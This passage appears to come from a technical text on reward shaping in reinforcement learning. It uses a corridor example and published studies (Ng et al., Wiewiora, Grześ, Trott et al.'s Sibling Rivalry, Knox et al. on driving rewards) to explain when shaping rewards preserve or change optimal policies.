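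Ranking a crash above staying parked does not make crashing optimal. A successful drive may still have the highest return of all, and a perfect driver would then never crash. The ranking matters when the agent can't be sure of succeeding, and so Knox and colleagues also calculated how much risk each reward function would tolerate. They looked for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

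G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

In the corridor, a successful trip earns 2, with 1 for progress and 1 for the goal. If the crash penalty is 1, a trip that ends in a crash in cell 5 earns −0.5. Setting out and staying put then have the same expected reward when the probability of success, p, is 0.2, so an agent that crashes on three trips out of four should still set out. The penalty would have to be about 2,000 to make the agent stay put unless it succeeds 99.9% of the time.

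Knox and colleagues converted these probabilities into kilometres per collision and compared them with estimates for human drivers. Under all nine reward functions, a car could crash more often than a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17 and still earn more reward by driving than by parking. Even under the strictest, it could crash about 2,000 times as often. The human estimate is rough, because it multiplies the crash rate of all drivers of that age by 37, and one of the nine papers used a racing video game, to which real safety standards don't apply. These caveats account for little of such a large gap.

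A practical argument for small crash penalties is that with large ones, a beginner may correctly learn that its own driving isn't worth the risk and stop moving. The agent in cell 0 similarly learned to stand still because every move was penalized. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, and suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to the value the designer wants as the agent improves.

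These results concern what the reward functions would favour, but Knox and colleagues did not find driving agents exploiting those rewards spectacularly. They suspect designers had already adjusted their rewards until the obvious failures disappeared. All eight teams that described their design process used trial and error. A milder failure remained in one racing agent, which took poor lines through corners partly because its reward favoured the centre of the track.

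It's hard to tell from most of these papers whether a driving failure came from the reward or from the learning. Knox and colleagues examined eight of the shaped reward functions in detail. None of the eight papers separated the shaping reward from the task reward, and only three reported the return their agents achieved. Knox and colleagues propose comparing returns, as in the corridor, for a recorded drive that contains the bad behaviour and a copy changed only enough to remove it. This is easier than specifying ideal driving, because the designer only has to correct one mistake.

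### Scoring an episode by its best reward

Circling and waiting are profitable because small rewards add up. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, proposed to stop adding them. Their agent maximises the largest discounted reward in the episode:

max(R₁, γR₂, γ²R₃, …)

In the corridor, this solves both problems. An agent that circles beside the goal with a bonus of 0.2 never scores more than 0.2, however long it circles, while finishing scores 1.2. With the closeness reward, waiting in cell 9 scores 0.09 and finishing scores at least 1. The method assumes that rewards are never negative, so a distance penalty needs a constant added to it first. Adding 0.5 to a penalty of −0.05 per cell gives the direct walk a score of 0.95, well above the pit's score of 0.

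Veviurko and colleagues write that the optimal policy stays the same as long as the action that reaches the goal has the highest reward. With discounting, the goal's reward must still be the highest after it is reduced for the delay. Suppose the agent gets 0.7 for entering cell 1. The goal is nine steps further on and counts for only 0.63 at the start, so an agent that has collected the 0.7 gains nothing by going on to the goal, but has no reason to avoid it either.

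The agent must also track the highest reward it has received so far, because its best action can depend on it. Veviurko and colleagues give an example without discounting. An agent that has already received 6 must choose between a gamble that gives 12 or 0 with equal probability and one that gives 9 or 7 with equal probability. The first gamble has a lower average, 6 against 8, but the agent's maximum can't fall below the 6 it already has, so its expected maximum is 9 with the first gamble and 8 with the second. Earlier versions of the method ignored this and could choose wrongly when outcomes were random.

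An agent that keeps credit for the best reward it has found can leave a local optimum to explore without losing anything. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it would give up reward for every step it spends away from a rewarding state.

Veviurko and colleagues tested the method with two standard algorithms, PPO and TD3, on a ball rolling through a maze. One of their rewards depended on the length of the shortest path to the goal, but only every k-th cell along that path gave a reward. When k was large, agents trained with the usual versions often settled in one of the rewarded cells. Agents trained to maximise the best reward learned to reach the goal for every k from 1 to 4. In two other tasks, a robot arm had to push or slide a puck to a target and was penalised at every step for the puck's distance from it. Ordinary TD3 failed completely at both tasks, while the new version learned both.

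These are good results about learning, but they are not a test of whether the method prevents circling or waiting. Veviurko and colleagues chose maze rewards that all had the same optimal policy, and the episodes did not end at the goal, so the agents had nothing to gain by waiting next to it. The argument that the method prevents both behaviors is based on the definition of the objective, as in the corridor.

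Under this definition, two routes that reach the goal at the same time get the same score, even if one wastes energy or damages something on the way, because a low reward at one step doesn't affect the maximum. For tasks in which penalties should accumulate, such as driving, maximising the best reward would discard information the designer needs.

### Changing the optimum on purpose

Sometimes the designer wants a different optimal policy. Hao's robot arm could not see the pillars it had to avoid, so it had to learn where they were from its rewards. It received a penalty of 0.2 for each step in which it collided with a pillar, but no penalty for passing a millimetre from one. Every extra step also carried a penalty. The optimal path therefore runs right along the pillar's surface, and an arm that followed the same path would hit a thicker pillar.

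Hao added a penalty for being within 8 cm of a pillar. At a clearance of x metres it was

1.5 × ((0.08 − x)/0.08)²

per step, so it rose from nothing at 8 cm to 0.375 at 4 cm and 1.5 at the surface. (Robotics researchers call this an artificial potential field. It is a cost for being in a place, and so is not potential-based shaping, despite the name.) Hao states plainly that the term changes the optimal policy by construction.

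The arm trained with this proximity penalty stayed an average of 47.9 mm from the pillars at its closest approach, compared with 9.6 mm for the arm trained without it. Hao trained both versions with pillars of radius 30 mm and then tested them with thicker ones. At 55 mm, the arm with the penalty still reached its target without a collision in 89.4% of attempts, compared with 9.5% for the other. Making the collision penalty 50 times as large was much less reliable. Only two of ten training runs with that larger penalty succeeded in at least half of their attempts at 55 mm, while all thirty runs with the proximity penalty did.

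The margin made the path about 19% longer. It did not significantly increase safe arrivals at the radius used in training, and by the end of training the arm reached its target in 93.5% of attempts, against 99.0% without the penalty. The new behaviour is therefore slightly worse on the training task, but better for a factory where the pillars might change, a possibility the original reward did not represent.

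Knox and colleagues would be wary of this approach. They recommend that a reward measure outcomes and leave the agent to work out how to achieve them, and a fixed clearance is an instruction about how to move. Varying the pillars' sizes during training would be closer to their advice, because skimming the surface would then cause collisions and the ordinary penalty would teach the arm to keep its distance. Hao deliberately left this out to test the arm on sizes it had not seen in training. Designers could vary the sizes if they knew which ones to expect, but a proximity penalty requires only a guess at how much room to leave.

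## Rewarding only the change in a potential function

Circling, waiting and stopping early can pay because the total of the distance rewards depends on the route the agent takes. Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of shaping reward whose total depends only on where the agent starts. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually an estimate of how promising the state is. The shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is then

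F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains the potential of the state it enters, discounted by one step, and loses the potential of the state it leaves. The term "potential" comes from physics. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares the potential to the height of an object in a field such as gravity, where the energy needed to move between two points doesn't depend on the path.

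Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward does not change which policies are optimal in any task, however poor the potential is. This property is called policy invariance. They also proved that any other form of shaping reward makes a wrong policy optimal in at least one task.

### Why the optimal policies stay the same

Suppose the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

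[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels the one from the third, and so on. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Only the two ends remain:

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode ends in a state with zero potential, the first term is zero. If the episode never ends, but γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, γ^N shrinks the first term towards zero. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions can't change. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

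The cancellation happens in every episode, not only on average. The original theorem is about policies that depend on the full state, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this per-episode cancellation to extend the guarantee to agents that see only a small area around them.

The proof that Klassen sets out uses the Bellman equation instead. This equation says that the value of an action under optimal play is its expected reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

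Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The result is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. For γ below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the optimal value of action a in state s of the shaped task must be Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

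The same identity holds for any policy, optimal or not. A policy that falls 0.03 short of the best return in the shaped task also falls exactly 0.03 short in the original one. This matters because training rarely reaches the exact optimum.

The identity also suggests an ideal potential. If Φ(s) equals V\*(s), the optimal value of the state, then every optimal value in the shaped task is zero. The best action gives an expected reward of zero and every worse action gives less, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Nobody knows V\* before solving the task, but a designer can try to approximate it.

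### The corridor again

Let the potential in the corridor be Φ(s) = −d/10, where d is the number of cells from s to the goal. The potential rises from −1 in cell 0 to 0 at the goal. In cell 4, a step forward now earns 0.125, a step back −0.065 and standing still 0.03.

The table covers the three distance rewards that went wrong earlier: the bonus of 0.2 for each step forward, the closeness reward with a weight of 0.1, and the penalty of 0.05 per cell of distance. The pit beside cell 0 ends the episode, so the pit's potential is 0.

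| Choice | Task reward alone | With the earlier distance reward | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| From cell 9: enter the goal, or circle forever | 1 or 0 | 1.2 or 1.95 | 1.1 or 0.1 |
| From cell 9: enter the goal, or wait forever | 1 or 0 | 1.1 or 1.8 | 1.1 or 0.1 |
| From cell 0: walk to the goal, or jump into the pit | 0.63 or 0 | −1.34 or 0 | 1.63 or 1 |

The potential adds 0.1 to the return of everything the agent can do from cell 9, and 1 to the return of everything it can do from cell 0. The return of the intended behaviour therefore exceeds the alternatives by exactly as much as it did under the task reward.

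Circling still earns a little. Stepping back from cell 9 loses 0.09, and stepping forward again earns 0.105 one step later, for a net gain of 0.00975 after discounting. But repeating this forever earns only 0.1 in total, and an agent that enters the goal at once gets the same 0.1 from shaping. The rule is simpler for tasks without discounting. Parr (2024) states in the lecture slides *Shaping* that the shaping rewards around any closed loop should then add up to zero.

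### Why signed progress is not quite the same

With this potential, the signed progress reward from the earlier designs, d(s) − d(s′) with distance measured as a fraction of the corridor, equals Φ(s′) − Φ(s). It lacks only the factor γ:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracket on the right doesn't change the optimal policy, so signed progress can change it only through the extra term. Here that term is −0.005 per step for each cell of distance left. Signed progress therefore gives the same ranking of policies as a small distance penalty.

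In the plain corridor that penalty does no harm, since going to the goal as fast as possible is already optimal. But suppose cell 0 contains a charging point, and the task reward is 0.04 for every step the agent stays there. Staying forever is worth 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, more than the 0.63 for walking to the goal, so staying is optimal. Under signed progress, staying is still worth 0.8, but walking earns an additional 0.80 on the way, for a total of 1.43, so the optimal policy changes to leaving.

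The exact form prevents this by giving the agent a reward of 0.05 for each step it stays in cell 0. If the agent stays forever, the discounted total of these rewards is 1, the same as the shaping total for the walk. Staying is then worth 1.8 and walking 1.63. The guarantee depends on this reward, even though rewarding the agent for standing still far from the goal looks like a mistake.

When γ = 1, the extra term is zero and the two forms agree. Parr notes that designers sometimes leave out the discount anyway.

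### Why no other form is always safe

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extend the theorem to games with several players. They also write out the counterexample behind the converse, modelled on the proof by Ng and colleagues. It needs only three states. From s₁ the agent can go straight to s₃, where nothing more happens, or it can go to s₂ first and then to s₃. Let Δ be the extra shaping reward for the longer route:

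Δ = F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, s₃) − F(s₁, s₃)

For a potential-based reward with Φ(s₃) = 0, Δ is always zero. If F has any other form, Δ is nonzero for some states. Suppose the task reward is Δ/2 for the direct move and zero for everything else. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 in the original task but worse by Δ/2 after shaping. If Δ is negative, the direct route is worse in the original task but better after shaping.

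One-sided progress, which rewards moving closer to the goal but doesn't penalize moving away, is an example. Let s₁ be at distance 0.1 from the goal, s₂ at distance 0.2, and s₃ the goal itself. Moving directly from s₁ to s₃ earns a progress reward of 0.1. The detour through s₂ earns nothing for the first step and a discounted 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19 for the second, so it earns Δ = 0.09 more. If the task itself gives a reward of 0.045 for the direct move and nothing otherwise, the agent should go straight to the goal. With shaping, going straight returns 0.145 and the detour returns 0.19, so the agent does better by taking the detour.

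The converse allows other shaping rewards to preserve the optimal policy in some tasks. In the corridor, for example, a one-sided bonus of 0.1 per cell does so. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes all the changes of reward that keep the optimal policies of a particular task, and potential-based shaping is only a part of that set. The new reward R′ qualifies if there are numbers Ψ(s) for which the expected value of R′ + γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) for each optimal action in state s and is smaller for all the others. But a designer has to know which actions are optimal to check this condition, and would then have little need for shaping.

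Most designers know something about how actions change the state, but not everything. The 1999 proof allows for a task in which an action might carry the agent from any state to any other, while the designer of a robot knows at least that it can't teleport. Jenner and colleagues proved that such knowledge often doesn't make other shaping rewards safe. Suppose the designer knows which moves are possible but not how likely they are, and wants a shaping reward that is safe for every task reward. Potential-based shaping with a bounded potential is still the only choice, provided that whenever two next states are possible, different actions could lead to them. Jenner and colleagues illustrate partial knowledge with a grid whose designer is unsure where the walls are.

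### The open-grid experiment

Ng and colleagues tried the method on a square grid with no obstacles, with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent could attempt to move in any of four directions. An attempt succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise sent the agent in a random direction. Each step had a reward of −1 and there was no discounting, so the optimal value of a state was minus the expected number of steps to the goal.

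Away from the edges, a random slip is as likely to help as to hurt. An attempt to move towards the goal therefore gains 0.8 cells on average, which gives a simple estimate of V\*:

Φ₀(s) = −(Manhattan distance to the goal)/0.8

In a ten-by-ten grid, for example, the start is 18 cells from the goal and the estimate is 22.5 steps. Ng and colleagues compared learning without shaping to learning with Φ₀ and with 0.5Φ₀.

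The arithmetic shows why both potentials could help. Without shaping, every step earns −1, whichever way the agent goes. At full strength each cell of progress adds 1.25, so an attempt to move towards the goal earns −1 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 0 on average and an attempt to move away earns −2. At half strength the averages are −0.5 and −1.5, a smaller gap, but the agent can still tell a good action from a bad one after a single step. According to Khabibullaev and Dandekar, Ng and colleagues thought that V\* was an especially good potential but that shaping could be useful even with a very different one.

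The open grid was a favourable test because it had no walls to make Manhattan distance misleading. Ng and colleagues also tried a grid in which the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, with a potential based on the number of flags collected so far.

### Shaping as a better first guess

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a Q-learning agent can get the same benefit without a shaping reward. The paper compares an agent that starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward with one that starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives only the task reward.

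Suppose that Q₀ is zero and each agent's first step in the corridor is from cell 0 to cell 1. The first agent expected 0 and received a shaping reward of 0.145, so its error is 0.145. The second agent expected −1. It received no reward and landed in a state that it values at −0.9, so its error is 0.95 × (−0.9) − (−1), which is also 0.145. Both agents therefore correct their estimates by the same amount. Wiewiora proved by induction that their updates remain equal as long as they have the same experiences.

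The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a given state. Most rules for choosing an action depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state. Examples include always choosing the action with the highest estimate, and choosing that action most of the time and a random one otherwise. The two agents behave identically under any such rule.

For an agent that keeps its estimates in a table, Wiewiora advises initializing them to the potential instead of using shaping. Shaping is still useful for neural networks, because their initial outputs are hard to set.

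The equivalence also explains why a bad potential can slow learning but can't change the optimal policy. It acts as a wrong first guess, which the agent needs experience to correct. Wiewiora warns that if the initial values are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions just to find the goal. In an environment without randomness, values that are too high avoid this, because when an action turns out worse than its estimated value, the agent switches to one it hasn't tried.

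The telescoping sum imposes another limit. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that this kind of shaping gives the agent no lasting incentive to explore, because the agent can't infer its distance from the goal by comparing returns. In the corridor, every failed attempt from cell 0 that ends in a terminal state has a shaping total of 1, however close to the goal the agent came. Unlike the end-of-episode distance penalty, potential-based shaping can therefore help only an algorithm that learns from individual steps.

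The potential can also change while the agent learns. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged, although shaping is then no longer equivalent to changing the agent's initial values. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on their result to keep improving a potential throughout training.

### What happens when an episode ends

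The telescoping sum leaves a term γ^N Φ(s_N) for the last state of the episode. The agent's actions determine where and when the episode ends, so this term can change the optimal policy unless it is zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with a potential of 0, the agent gets 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. If γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent prefers the first, even though it has no task reward.

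Setting the potential of the last state to zero fixes the problem, because the shaping reward on the final step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step, but this only moves the problem back one step, to differences in potential between the states just before the end.

Giving all terminal states the same nonzero potential guarantees the same optimal policy only if there is no discounting and every episode ends. Suppose the goal and the pit in the corridor both have potential C. The pit is one step away, so reaching it adds 0.95C to the return, while reaching the goal, ten steps away, adds 0.599C. If C is above about 1.8, jumping into the pit becomes optimal.

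If terminal potentials are set to zero and the other potentials are negative, entering any terminal state from state s earns a positive reward, −Φ(s), even if the terminal state is a disaster. An agent in cell 0 gets 1 for jumping into the pit and only 0.145 for a step towards the goal. Reaching the goal is still better by 0.63 over the whole episode, but an agent can't learn this until it has reached the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that such rewards would cause more deaths early in training and then measured an increase.

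In *Reward Machines* (2020), Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues came across the same effect in a task where an agent has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations, which ends the episode in failure. With automatically computed potentials and γ = 0.9, the agent received 0.09 for each idle step before it had the coffee and 0.1 afterwards, but 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration. They could not give the bad endings a lower potential than the good ones without losing the guarantee, because a nonzero potential at an ending changes the task reward for ending there.

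Time limits raise the same question, because an episode can then stop in any state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar left the last state's potential at its usual value when time ran out, which makes the guarantee approximate. With a limit of 50 steps in the corridor, that potential is multiplied by 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.077. An agent that stays in cell 0 gets a shaping total of 0.923, and one that walks to cell 9 and waits there gets 0.992. This difference is small compared with the 0.63 for reaching the goal. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's tasks, with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the factor was about 0.04. Without discounting, it would be 1 and the error would not shrink.

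Grześ's stricter rule sets the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. This restores the exact guarantee, but the agent receives a sudden reward or penalty in whatever state it occupies when time runs out.

### Adding a constant to the potential

Raising the potential of every nonterminal state by a constant c lowers the reward by c on the step that ends the episode and by c(1 − γ) on every other step. The discounted total falls by c whether the agent reaches the goal, falls into the pit or wanders forever, so the optimal policies stay the same.

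The constant can still greatly affect learning. With Φ = −d/10, an agent gets 0.05 for each step it stands still in cell 0. Suppose all its estimates start at zero, it always picks the action with the highest estimate, and it happens to try standing still first. Its estimate for standing still rises above zero, so it keeps standing still and never tries moving right unless something forces it to explore.

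Adding 1 gives the potential 1 − d/10. Standing still now earns 0 in cell 0 and −0.045 in cell 9, and jumping into the pit from cell 0 earns 0 instead of 1. A step forward from cell 0 earns 0.095, so the agent has reason to repeat it. The cost comes at the end, because the step into the goal now has a shaping reward of −0.9, which cancels most of the goal reward of 1. (Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried this shift on agents that had become stuck in loops, and it did not cure them.)

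Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to choose the constant shift. If every estimate starts at Q_init, the first update raises an action's estimate when the reward is above (1 − γ)Q_init and lowers it when the reward is below. The best shift therefore puts the reward for progress above this threshold and all other rewards at or below it. They tested this with Q-learning on a grid, using a potential based on Manhattan distance. When the only task reward was 1 for reaching the goal, they tried initial values of −1, 0 and 1, and each time the agent found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only with the shift that matched the initial value.

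The results were less reliable when the task reward was −1 for every step. With initial values of zero and γ = 0.95, the matching shift lowers the potential by 20, which adds 20 to the reward for ending an episode in any way. Müller and Kudenko followed Grześ's rule, so running out of time counted as an ending. In some runs the agent learned very quickly, but in others it kept returning to a place where the time limit had once cut an episode off. The optimal policy was the same in every run, and in theory enough random exploration would have freed the stuck agents.

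Adding a constant can't fix a potential that changes very little at each step. Suppose the agent in the corridor moved only a tenth of a cell at a time, with γ still 0.95. A step forward would raise the potential 1 − d/10 by 0.01, but discounting would take away 5% of the new potential. Wherever the potential was above 0.19, which is most of the corridor, moving forward would earn a negative reward. With the negative potential −d/10, a small step back would earn a positive reward wherever the potential was below −0.19. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential has this problem for small enough steps. They use a potential that grows exponentially, so that the smallest step that earns a reward with the right sign is the same everywhere.

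A robot that makes many decisions per second moves very little between them. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to run, with 100 decisions per second and a discount factor of 0.99. They found that discounting inside the shaping term could make learning unstable, so they used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and gave up exact invariance. The departure from invariance was small, because the leftover term (1 − γ)Φ(s′) is the same as adding a reward of Φ(s′)/100.

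Jeon and colleagues used three potentials, for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 m and symmetrical legs, and compared them with rewarding the same quantities directly at every step. The potentials made learning only slightly faster. Their main advantage was that the weights needed less careful tuning. When each weight was varied from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, running performance changed far less with the potentials than with direct rewards. With direct rewards, the robot ran at an average height of 0.596 m, almost exactly the 0.60 m the designers had guessed. With the potentials, it settled at 0.639 m and scored slightly better on the original running task.

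## Obstacles, misleading distances and learning that gets stuck

Potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but the agent still has to find that policy. An obstacle can make this much harder if the only route to the goal first leads away from it, because the first steps along that route lower the agent's reward. The agent may then settle at a nearby dead end and never learn to reach the goal.

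### A corridor bent round a wall

Suppose the corridor bends into a U. Cells 0 to 4 run up the left side, cell 5 is at the top, and cells 6 to 10 run down the right side, with a wall between the two sides. The goal in cell 10 is now two cells to the right of the start, but the agent still needs ten steps to reach it. The straight-line distance is 2 at the start, rises to 4.47 in cell 4, and doesn't drop below 2 until cell 9.

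Suppose also that the designer uses the end-of-episode penalty on straight-line distance, without discounting. An agent that stands still in cell 0 gets −2, and one that reaches the goal gets 1. But an agent that ends in cell 1 gets −2.24, and one that ends in cell 4 gets −4.47, so standing still is a local optimum.

An agent can fall back into this local optimum even after it has found the goal. If it reaches the goal on some attempts and ends in cell 4 on all the others, setting out is better than standing still only if it succeeds more than 45% of the time. A beginner's success rate is likely to be far lower. (In an environment so random that no policy could reach 45%, standing still might be optimal, and the reward itself would be at fault.)

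The potential-based form doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the potential is minus half the straight-line distance to the goal, so it starts at −1, and γ is again 0.95. A step forward from cell 0 then earns −0.06, and standing still earns 0.05. Walking to the goal is still better than standing still by 0.63 over the whole episode, as the theorem guarantees, but standing still earns a higher immediate reward. If the potential is instead minus the number of steps left divided by 10, a step forward earns 0.145 and standing still earns 0.05.

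### Mazes that PPO never solved

Trott and colleagues first demonstrated the problem on a warped circular track. The agent had five steps to move along the track and received the end-of-episode reward described above. The track bent so that one point was closer to the goal than the points on either side, and the agent learned to stop there.

The next experiment used a maze of 10 by 10 units, with exactly one path between any two squares. The agent started near the bottom left corner and had 50 steps to reach a goal near the top right. It received its own coordinates and the goal's, but no information about the walls. It trained with PPO and the end-of-episode distance reward. In five training runs, it never reached the goal. It consistently learned to go to a corridor at the top of the maze that was close to the goal in a straight line but did not lead there.

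The other maze was U-shaped, and the robot in it was the "ant", a simulated walker. Every 20 time steps, one policy chose a nearby target, and another policy moved the legs to reach it. The start and the goal were always at opposite ends, so the robot could not begin with easy goals and work up to harder ones. PPO with the distance reward again failed in every run, because the robot got stuck at the local optimum by the wall.

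Trott and colleagues tested two methods without a distance reward, and neither solved either maze reliably. One was hindsight experience replay, which reuses failed attempts, and the other was a curiosity reward for reaching states that the agent predicts badly. Each found the goal in only one of five runs in the point maze. In the ant maze, hindsight replay found it in three of five runs and curiosity in two.

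### Sibling Rivalry

A designer who knows where the agent gets stuck can reward it for ending somewhere else. Trott and colleagues call such a place an anti-goal. If the agent ends in state s, the goal is g and the anti-goal is ḡ, the reward is 1 for success and otherwise

min(0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ))

The agent loses reward for being far from the goal and gains reward for being far from the anti-goal, but the total for a failed attempt cannot exceed zero. On the circular track, making the dead end the anti-goal was enough for the agent to learn to reach the goal quickly.

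In most tasks, the designer doesn't know where the dead ends are, and they may change as the agent learns. Trott and colleagues' method, Sibling Rivalry, estimates them from the agent's own behaviour:

1. The agent makes two attempts, called sibling rollouts, with the same policy, start and goal.
2. Each attempt receives the reward above, with the final state of the other attempt as its anti-goal.
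3. The agent always learns from the attempt that ended farther from the goal. It learns from the closer one only if that attempt reached the goal, or if the two ended within a chosen distance ε of each other.
4. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO updates the policy, and the agent makes new pairs of attempts.

The table shows how this works in the bent corridor when the other attempt ended in cell 0, the dead end.

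| Agent ends in | Steps left | Straight-line distance | End-of-episode distance reward | Sibling Rivalry reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | 10 | 2.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Cell 2 | 8 | 2.83 | −2.83 | −0.83 |
| Cell 4 | 6 | 4.47 | −4.47 | −0.47 |
| Cell 5 | 5 | 4.12 | −4.12 | 0 |
| Cell 8 | 2 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
| Cell 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary distance reward falls as the agent moves up the left side, but the Sibling Rivalry reward rises because the agent moves away from where the other attempt ended faster than it moves away from the goal. From cell 5 to cell 9 the Sibling Rivalry reward stays at zero, so it gives no further guidance there until the other attempts also start to end somewhere new.

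The method discards the attempt that came closer to the goal because learning from it can leave the agent stuck. Suppose one attempt ends in cell 0 and the other in cell 4. The attempt in cell 0 is 2 from the goal and 4 from its anti-goal, so its reward is 0, while the attempt in cell 4 gets −0.47. An agent that learned from both would learn to stay in cell 0. Trott and colleagues argue that training tends to make closer attempts more common, so the closer attempt shows where the agent is about to get stuck.

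Once most attempts succeed, the anti-goal is usually at or near the goal. The two distances in the formula then nearly cancel, and a failed attempt gets a reward of about 0. The reward is then effectively the original sparse one, so the designer doesn't have to remove the shaping.

PPO with Sibling Rivalry found the goal in all five runs in both mazes. The main difficulty is choosing ε. Trott and colleagues tried every whole number from 0 to 10 in the point maze. With low values, the agent discarded too many of its closer attempts and progressed slowly. With high values, it learned from nearly all of them and got stuck in the top corridor again. The method is most sensitive to ε where the distance is most misleading. In a straight corridor every value they tried worked, but in the longest U-shaped maze the agent succeeded only with a carefully chosen one.

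Reviewers for the 2019 NeurIPS conference found Trott and colleagues' method simple and effective but somewhat heuristic, and were unsure why it worked. At their suggestion, the published paper compares it with a reward for visiting many regions of the maze, which led to the goal slightly sooner but less consistently. Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021), in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping*, point out that anti-goals can create new local optima, so they don't guarantee a solution. This objection is fair for a fixed anti-goal, but Sibling Rivalry reduces the risk by choosing new anti-goals for every pair of attempts. Trott and colleagues have experimental evidence that this is enough, but no proof.

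### Getting stuck without a wall

A distance reward can trap an agent even when the agent never has to move away from the goal. Trott and colleagues gave an agent a 13-by-13 grid of pixels, all switched off, and asked it to reproduce a pattern. The agent could lower the distance, measured as the number of wrong pixels, with every pixel it switched, but PPO with the distance reward made no progress.

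The agent's early, nearly random behaviour caused the problem. If a pattern has 20 of the 169 pixels on, switching on a random pixel is right only about 12% of the time. The agent therefore learned to stop switching pixels before it could learn which ones to switch. In a similar task, an agent that had to build a given structure in the video game Minecraft stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Sibling Rivalry worked in both tasks.

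Robotics researchers had already run into this problem. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) used DDPG with hindsight replay to train a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and pick up a box and hold it in the air. The arm learned all three tasks almost perfectly when the reward depended only on whether the object was at its target.

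They then replaced this reward with one based on the object's distance from the target:

λ|g − s|^p − |g − s′|^p

Here s and s′ are the object's positions before and after the step, and g is the target. The reward is a penalty for distance at every step when λ = 0 and a signed progress reward when λ = 1. The power p determines whether the distance is plain or squared. The arm failed at all three tasks under every version of this reward, with or without hindsight replay. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rescaling the distances, limiting large ones and rewarding the gripper for approaching the object, but none of this helped.

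In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that this happened because the reward penalized clumsy pushes before the arm had learned to push accurately. A simple calculation supports this explanation. If the box is 20 cm from its target and the arm knocks it 5 cm in a random direction, the squared distance rises on average from 400 to 425, because a push away from the target adds more to the squared distance than an equal push towards it removes. An untrained arm therefore gets a better reward on average by leaving the box alone. Squared distance still failed, although it was the best of the versions they tried.

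Their other explanation is that the distance reward differs greatly from the success condition, which only requires the object to end up within a certain radius of the target. An agent that is good at keeping the total distance low may not be good at finishing within that radius.

This result is now mainly of historical interest, because DDPG later learned from distance rewards in Plappert and colleagues' experiments. It shows that a distance reward can make an otherwise successful method fail, but not that distance rewards always fail for pushing.

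### Measuring the distance round obstacles

When a wall causes the problem, the obvious remedy is to measure distance along a route the agent can take. In the bent corridor, the number of remaining steps falls with every step forward, so this measure doesn't create a dead end.

The simplest way to do this is to mark the route by hand. Singh and Makhabel (2026), in *Language-Guided Hierarchical Locomotion for Small-Scale Bipedal Robots*, trained an agent to steer a 25 cm walking robot through an S-shaped maze. When they rewarded it for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal, the agent headed directly for the goal and pressed against the nearest wall. They then placed ten waypoints along the 4.8 m route and rewarded progress from each one to the next. With this reward, the agent learned to solve the maze every time in a simplified simulation, and in seven out of seven runs in a full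 simulation of the robot. But the designers had to know the route in advance, and the waypoints would not help in a maze with a different layout.

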